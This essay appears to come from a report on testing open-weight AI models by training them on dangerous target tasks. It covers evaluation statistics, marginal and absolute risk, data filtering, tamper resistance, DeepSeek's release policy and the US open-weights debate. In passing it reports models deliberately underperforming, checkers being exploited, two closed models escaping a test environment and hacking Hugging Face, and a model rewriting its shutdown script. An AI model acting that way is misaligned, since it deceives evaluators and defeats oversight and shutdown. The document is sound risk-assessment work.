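| Exploited checker | The reward rises, but the transcripts contain no real progress | Confirm successes with a second checker that training never used |
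| Too few steps | The partial score is still rising when the run ends, or almost no group had mixed rewards | Continue the run, or change the reward |
| One lucky run | A single success that other runs don't repeat | Run both copies again with new random choices |
| Tasks selected after the fact | The report covers fewer tasks than the evaluator started with | Publish results for the whole list |

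Leaks are hard to rule out for tasks that have been public for years. Blocking websites, as Wallace and colleagues did, doesn't remove solutions that were in the model's pre-training data. The unchanged copy was trained on them too, so comparing the copies is still partly useful, but success may be weak evidence that the model could reach a target nobody has solved. New tasks, like the protocols biologists wrote up for the gpt-oss study, are better. If the real targets also have published solutions, an adversary will use them, and the evaluator should test that case separately.

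The number of training steps can be misleading when the reward is pass or fail, because under the standard method a group of attempts that all fail leaves the weights unchanged. An evaluator might run 25,600 attempts over 400 steps, see no success, and report that training didn't help, when the weights had never changed. A report should therefore give the number of groups in which the attempts earned different rewards. If that number is zero, the result is a large pass@k test of the original model.

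A single success confirmed by the second checker proves that the task is possible, but not that training was responsible or that the next adversary would succeed with the same effort. The fastest of several runs can be far quicker than the average, as in the SDPO experiment.

Selecting tasks after seeing the results can make useless training appear to work. Suppose training has no effect, and both copies have a 10% chance of solving each of 40 tasks within the budget. On average, the trained copy will solve between three and four tasks that the unchanged copy misses. A report that described only those tasks would leave out about as many that only the unchanged copy solved.

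A model might also deliberately underperform during such training, so a failure is not always proof of inability.

### What a zero after training supports

If a trained copy fails, the result is evidence only about the method, checker and budget used. The strength of that evidence depends first on the number of runs. The formula for failed attempts also applies to failed runs, as long as the runs are independent.

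| Failed runs on one task | Upper bound on the chance that a run succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single failed run is almost no evidence against a method that works only some of the time. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of success. An evaluator who makes five runs will see only failures about a third of the time, while an adversary who can pay for ten has an 89% chance of at least one success. Running many tasks once each doesn't solve this, because the failures then limit only the average chance of success across tasks, and one task could still be easy to train on.

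A score of zero is fairly reassuring if the harmless comparison task succeeded, the rewards varied enough to train on, and the partial score stayed flat while the evaluator doubled the budget several times and tried more than one method. It is much less reassuring if the partial score was still rising or the checker gave every attempt the same score. Evaluators who know the solution can also give the trained copy the first steps to test whether a single obstacle caused the zero.

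A score of zero, even from a well-run test, becomes outdated as methods improve. It can support a limited claim, for example that an individual with public tools and $10,000 would probably fail at this task today, but not the claim that the model is unable to do the task.

A developer could publish the details in a few lines, which would let others judge how strong the claim is. For one task, the developer might report five runs of 25,600 attempts, starting from a version without refusals and using milestone rewards. Each run cost $730 at December 2026 prices, and none produced a confirmed success. The unchanged copy gave the same result, and the harmless comparison task was solved in four runs of five.

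## Deciding whether to release the weights

The evaluator plots the chance of success against the money spent. The same curve can support releasing the weights or withholding them, depending on whether the developer compares it with a fixed limit or with what attackers can already do.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and safety margins

Absolute risk is the risk that attackers will cause severe harm with the model, whatever else is available to them. A developer who judges a release by absolute risk sets a limit in advance, often called a red line, and does not publish a model that crosses it. The safety margin is the distance between a model's estimated risk and the red line. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk from existing models and tools.

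For one task and an attacker with budget b, the marginal risk is

M(b) = S_after(b) − S_before(b),

where S_before(b) is the attacker's best chance of success with what already exists and S_after(b) is the best chance once the new model is available too. M(b) is never negative, because the attacker can ignore the new model.

In this invented example, a developer trains a new model to break into a copy of a company's network. The model fails at $500 but succeeds in one run out of ten at $50,000 per run. The best existing open model also succeeds in one run out of ten, but at $80,000 per run. Suppose for now that both success rates are exactly 10%. The table uses the budgets suggested earlier for an individual, a criminal group, a well-funded organisation and a state.

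| Attacker's budget | Chance before release | Chance after release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Cannot afford a full run | Cannot afford a full run | Unknown |
| $100,000 | 10% | 19% | 9 points |
| $1 million | 72% | 88% | 16 points |
| $10 million | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost none |

Suppose the red line is that nobody with $1 million should have more than a 10% chance. The new model fails this absolute test because it raises the chance to 88%. It would pass a marginal test that allowed an increase of up to 20 points, because the chance with the existing model is already 72%. Nobody can recall the existing model, so withholding the new one would only keep the chance at 72%, which is still over the red line.

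The tests can also disagree the other way round. If a developer allows an increase of at most two percentage points, a model that raises the chance from zero to 5% fails the marginal test but stays under the red line.

A developer can express the safety margin in money, as the cost of reaching a 10% chance divided by the red-line budget. The new model reaches 10% at $50,000, a twentieth of the $1 million budget, so it has no margin. A model that needed $3 million would have a margin of three. Even that may be too small, because in the earlier calculation, cheaper chips and a better method cut an attacker's costs about sixfold in the two years after release.

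These figures are less precise than they look. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%, so an attacker with $1 million could have anywhere from about a 5% chance of success to near certainty. Ten more failed runs would cost $500,000 and lower the upper bound on the true rate to 25%. The marginal test is even less certain, because it subtracts one uncertain estimate from another. It also requires the evaluator to train the existing model as hard as the new one, which OpenAI did not do when it compared gpt-oss with other open models.

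Attackers may have easier options than training a model. If someone could buy a working login to the network for $5,000, the new model would add nothing for any attacker with that much money. A developer who compares the new model only with other models will therefore overstate the marginal risk.

But the table describes a single attacker. If 100 criminal groups each spent $100,000 on a target like this one, the release would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 10 to 19.

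### How small steps add up

The new model cuts the price of a 10% chance by 37.5%, from $80,000 to $50,000. Suppose every developer considers a cut below 40% acceptable and compares its model with the best one already published. If each later release makes the same proportional cut, the price falls to about $31,000, $20,000, $12,000 and then $7,600. The fifth release brings the task within the individual's budget, although every release was acceptable under the rule.

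Measuring every release against a fixed starting point would prevent this. If the rule allowed a total cut of no more than half from the original $80,000, the second release would break it. But once a rival has published a model that does the task for $31,000, the rule would still block an equally capable one, which hardly protects anybody and denies the model to people who would have used it for something harmless. The marginal test is good for estimating the effect of one decision when everyone else's are already made, but bad for estimating the effect of a rule that every developer follows.

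A developer can reduce the problem by using both tests and recording the total risk added by its successive releases. It would still need other developers' results to see the whole series, and few developers publish them in a form that allows this.

### The choices between publishing and withholding

A developer can postpone releasing the weights but can't recall them once they are out. This makes waiting more attractive when the test results are unclear, although users go without the model in the meantime.

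The case for publishing the weights is strongest when the curve stays near zero at several times the largest budget the developer is worried about. The other good reason to publish is that an existing open model performs as well after the same training at the same cost. This reason is weaker because it depends on other developers having made sound decisions.

**Delay** helps if something will improve during the wait. If a model is good at finding flaws in widely used software, its developer can report the flaws it finds and give the software's makers time to fix them. A few months' delay helps much less with a danger that nobody can fix in that time. Delay can also make a release look safer because other models catch up. With open-weight models about four months behind on AISI's short security tasks, a leading model held back for that long might add little marginal risk by then, though its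 absolute risk would be just as high.

With **staged or monitored access**, the developer lets people use the model before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues note that this lets developers spot unexpected uses and change their plans. Thinking Machines also suggests admitting vetted defenders first, and warns that the stages have to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. Months without serious misuse would be reassuring about ordinary customers, but weak evidence about a careful attacker, who can wait until the weights are available to download.

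Hosted fine-tuning also lets outsiders train the model, but the provider can see when a customer makes thousands of attempts at one target. An honest entrant in a programming contest would produce the same pattern, so someone has to check what the target is. A customer who exports a LoRA add-on can't use it without the original weights, which the provider keeps. If the provider later publishes those weights, customers will be able to use every add-on they exported earlier.

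A developer can also publish a smaller model. Qwen3-8B did worse than gpt-oss-120b on the Erdős problem, but a small model costs less to train and can be used to guide a much larger one. The smaller model therefore needs its own tests, including one that pairs it with a stronger model.

The case for withholding the weights is strongest when the model succeeds cheaply and repeatedly at a task that could cause severe harm, no existing open model can do it, and defenders can't block it soon. Withholding doesn't remove all the danger. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13. But OpenAI still held the weights and could stop running the models.

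In the invented example, the developer doesn't know how the model performs at spending levels between $500 and $50,000. It should test that range while customers use the model through a monitored service. If the model succeeded at $5,000, releasing the weights would let thousands of individuals do a task they can't do now. That would matter more than making the task cheaper for groups that can already do it.

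### Can safeguards inside the weights raise the attacker's price?

Since an attacker can switch off external filters and train away refusals, researchers have tried the more ambitious approaches of keeping dangerous material out of the training data and training the model to resist later changes.

Casper and colleagues think that anyone with enough data and enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at best make removal burdensome. A safeguard should therefore be judged by how much it adds to the cost of an attack. If an attack costs $50,000 and removing the safeguard costs another $200, the safeguard has achieved very little. Once one group has paid to remove it, that group can share the modified model with others. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

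#### Filtering the training data

The best-known positive result comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues trained models with about seven billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to dangerous biology in the training data. Filtering out these documents greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no visible loss in other abilities. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

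Training on 300 million tokens would cost about $220 at the hosted price given earlier for gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. The study therefore tested the safeguard against an attacker with a small computing bill, though collecting that much relevant text could take far more effort. It does not show what an attacker could do with $50,000.

According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model afterwards, but it also discarded many harmless documents. If a filter fails, the developer may not find out until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering.

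Other results are less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and Scale AI and its partners recovered harmful knowledge from filtered biology models. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a great deal. Developers seldom publish how much they removed, so outsiders can't easily work out why one attempt succeeded and another failed. Existing studies suggest that removing a whole area of science protects a model better than removing a narrow topic or trying to filter out an attitude such as toxicity.

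#### Training a model to resist tampering

In tamper-resistant training, the developer attacks its own model. In one version, a program fine-tunes a temporary copy on harmful material, measures how much the copy learned, and adjusts the original so that it would learn less from the same attack. After many rounds, harmful fine-tuning should become slow or ineffective.

Attackers can use a different attack from the one the developer prepared for. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two published defences and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. In some cases, changing the random order of the training examples was enough. A developer who tries one attack, sees it fail and calls the safeguard durable may have shown only that the attack was weak. A more useful report would include the cheapest successful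 attack found by a team trying hard to break the safeguard, and its cost.

#### Missing knowledge and missing skill

Most of these defences are meant to stop a model learning from dangerous documents, but training on the target task may require only a verifier. Whether filtering still helps depends on what the model lacks.

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so the rewards from 25,600 attempts carry at most as much information as 3,200 characters of plain text, or about a page. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, most results are predictable failures and the total falls to about 290 bits, or roughly 36 characters. Training of this kind can strengthen an approach that the model already tries occasionally, but it can't supply a textbook's worth of missing knowledge. Sometimes, though, the attacker needs only a few bits, such as the 20 or so in a six-digit code.

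Error messages and search results carry much more information. In software, the target program, its documentation and error messages can supply most of the missing facts, and the model can build skill through trial and error. Filtering probably protects better in laboratory biology, where the relevant facts may come only from dangerous documents or slow experiments. A developer also can't filter out general programming ability without ruining the product. Casper and colleagues list hacking and defensive security as a case where the harmful and useful abilities may be too closely connected to separate.

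Filtering can still make reward-based training harder by lowering the model's starting success rate. If it cuts the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the unchanged model's chance of at least one success in 25,600 attempts falls from near certainty to 23%. Training with a pass-or-fail reward would then probably never begin to improve the model. A graded reward would remove part of this protection.

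The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used dangerous text, not rewards from a verifier, so they don't settle how much filtering adds to the cost of training with a verifier. A direct test would take two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, and use verifier rewards to train both on a harmless task that depends on the filtered facts. Plotting success against spending for each model would show how much filtering adds to the cost of reaching a given success rate.

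### How developers decide

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of most of its models, released a 12-page policy on December 3, 2026. By the next day the policy had disappeared from the company's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which worked from copies that readers had saved. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) describes the policy as China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open weights.

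DeepSeek approves hosted access and publication separately, so a model can pass for one and fail for the other. It compares each new model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed ones in four fields: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Based on this comparison, it places the model in one of three tiers in each field.

| Tier | The model's position in the field | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
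|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

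DeepSeek thus applies a marginal test, then an absolute one. The invented model would be in L2 if the leading closed models could do the task more cheaply, and DeepSeek would then have to ask whether the model crossed a red line. The tiers also limit the problem of small steps, because a model can't set a new record among open models and stay in L1. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek also commits to recording both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of each release to risk. For L2 models, it prefers protective measures that still work after the weights are released.

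A weakness of the L1 tier is that if the strongest open model is already over a red line, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one without a red-line analysis. A weaker model can still add risk if it is much cheaper to run or responds better to training, and comparing benchmark scores won't reveal either.

DeepSeek turns off its hosted service's filters when it tests any model it intends to publish. This matters because filters can change the results. In a recent Concordia AI evaluation, one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off, ChinaTechNews reports. But switching off filters is a much milder test than training the model on a dangerous task, and none of the news accounts mentions such training as a requirement.

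DeepSeek also treats a model's tendencies as part of its risk, so a model that can deceive people counts as more dangerous if it is inclined to do so (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). That makes sense for accidents and for hosted models, but it offers little protection from an attacker with the weights, who can train the model to have that inclination.

The safety margin is the hardest part to judge from outside. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its analysis of the margin. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and teams including safety, law and product, and can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek does promise to keep its safety evaluators in a separate part of the organisation from the staff who manage releases, and to explain in each model's documentation why it decided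 to release the model. If DeepSeek published the margin as a ratio, along with the budget it assumes an attacker has, outsiders could check the decision without learning much about how to carry out an attack.

Thinking Machines put more weight on marginal risk when it decided to publish Inkling, since Inkling was not among the most capable models. It considered a finding of no new dangerous ability insufficient, and also asked whether the model's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make existing dangers easier to exploit. That partly covers the weakness in DeepSeek's L1 tier. For later models, the company proposes choosing the most open option the evidence supports at each stage, and asking whether defenders are ready as well as whether the model is safe. A model it holds back today could become safe enough to publish as defences improve.

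OpenAI's study of gpt-oss used both an absolute test, whether the model reached the "High" threshold for biology, and a marginal test, how it compared with other open models. Of these three developers, only OpenAI has published a detailed account of training a model to be more capable in dangerous fields before deciding whether to release its weights.

观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced another approach, which is to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before publishing the weights. This will be an important result if they can do it without making the models worse at ordinary programming. They should also measure how much training it takes to restore the ability, preferably for a single target.

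### The American debate over restrictions

In the United States, much of the argument in 2026 was about China. President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary review of new models, and in mid-July a senior official did not rule out further action on open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Then Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

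The head of the White House science office accused Moonshot of training K3 through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers of open models. The year before, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have kept American companies from using their models without a licence.

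On July 24, a large group of companies including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task or depending on one supplier. They also think relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace, but they respond that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'.

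Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, and limits on chip exports and industrial-scale distillation.

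The two camps are closer than the dispute suggests, since both oppose a blanket ban and want models tested. They differ over whether a powerful model should have to pass a test before its weights are released. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That can work for a closed model, because the developer can respond after something goes wrong, but once weights are open, harm comes too late to change the decision to release them. A confirmed success in a training test can demonstrate the danger before release, so the signatories could support such tests without giving up their principle.

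An article in Tech Policy Press takes this middle position, arguing that banning open models is a terrible idea but that this is no reason to exempt their developers from reducing foreseeable risks. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups can't build a frontier model, so if American developers stopped publishing weights, many would build on Chinese models instead. This is a strong argument against a unilateral American ban, but a weaker one against a pre-release test, which most models might pass.

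The government's voluntary framework gave companies a way to cooperate with the government before release, but left open whether developers should release weights. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it includes an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. In early August, sources told The Daily Signal that it did not cover open models but might later.

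Sanctions on a Chinese developer could stop American businesses from using its models, but they wouldn't stop an attacker with one target who already has a copy. Controls on advanced chips can slow the development of the next large model, but they do little to prevent a training run as cheap as the one in the speed contest. Khawam argues more generally that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights only if governments apply them at the right points in the chain. For target-task training, the obvious point is before the developer publishes the weights.

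### Attackers and defenders with the same model

Defenders can use target-task training too. A company can download an open model, train it to break into a copy of the company's own network, and fix the weaknesses it finds. The company has several advantages over an attacker because it can use its own source code, make an exact copy of the target, and run as many attempts as it likes without hiding. A closed model may not be an option, since some organisations can't send that code to an outside provider and the model may refuse the work.

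Defence can help even though an attacker needs only one flaw and the defenders have to deal with many. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each one. Without defence, the attacker will almost certainly find at least one. If the defenders get to work first and have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each flaw, the attacker's chance of finding at least one that remains falls to 46%.

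The true figure could be better than that, because two people using the same model in the same way will tend to find the same flaws. If defenders go first, they remove those the model is good at finding. This favours staged access, in which trusted defenders get the model before the weights are public. The figure could also be worse, because after a flaw is found, someone has to write a repair and every user has to install it. Thinking Machines points out that a capable open model could speed up attacks on the many unpatched systems.

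Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. This shows how much defenders can gain from AI, even without published weights. Anyone who judges a release by its marginal risk should also consider its marginal benefit, which is what open weights add to the closed models that defenders can already use. That benefit will be largest for organisations that can't afford a closed model or can't share their data with its provider.

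Open weights allow research that closed access often can't support. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek R1, which allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could test their method on gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI had published its weights, and Wei and colleagues used an open model to measure how cheaply an attacker could improve one. Without such releases, outsiders would know much less about the dangers of open weights. But much of this research doesn't need the latest model, so delaying the release of the most capable models would preserve many of the benefits.

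Software makers can repair a program in days and send the repair to millions of computers, but a vaccine or treatment takes far longer to develop and distribute. If a trained model succeeded at a software task and a biological task at similar cost, a short delay and early access for defenders might be enough for the software task, while the biological task would call for a much larger safety margin.
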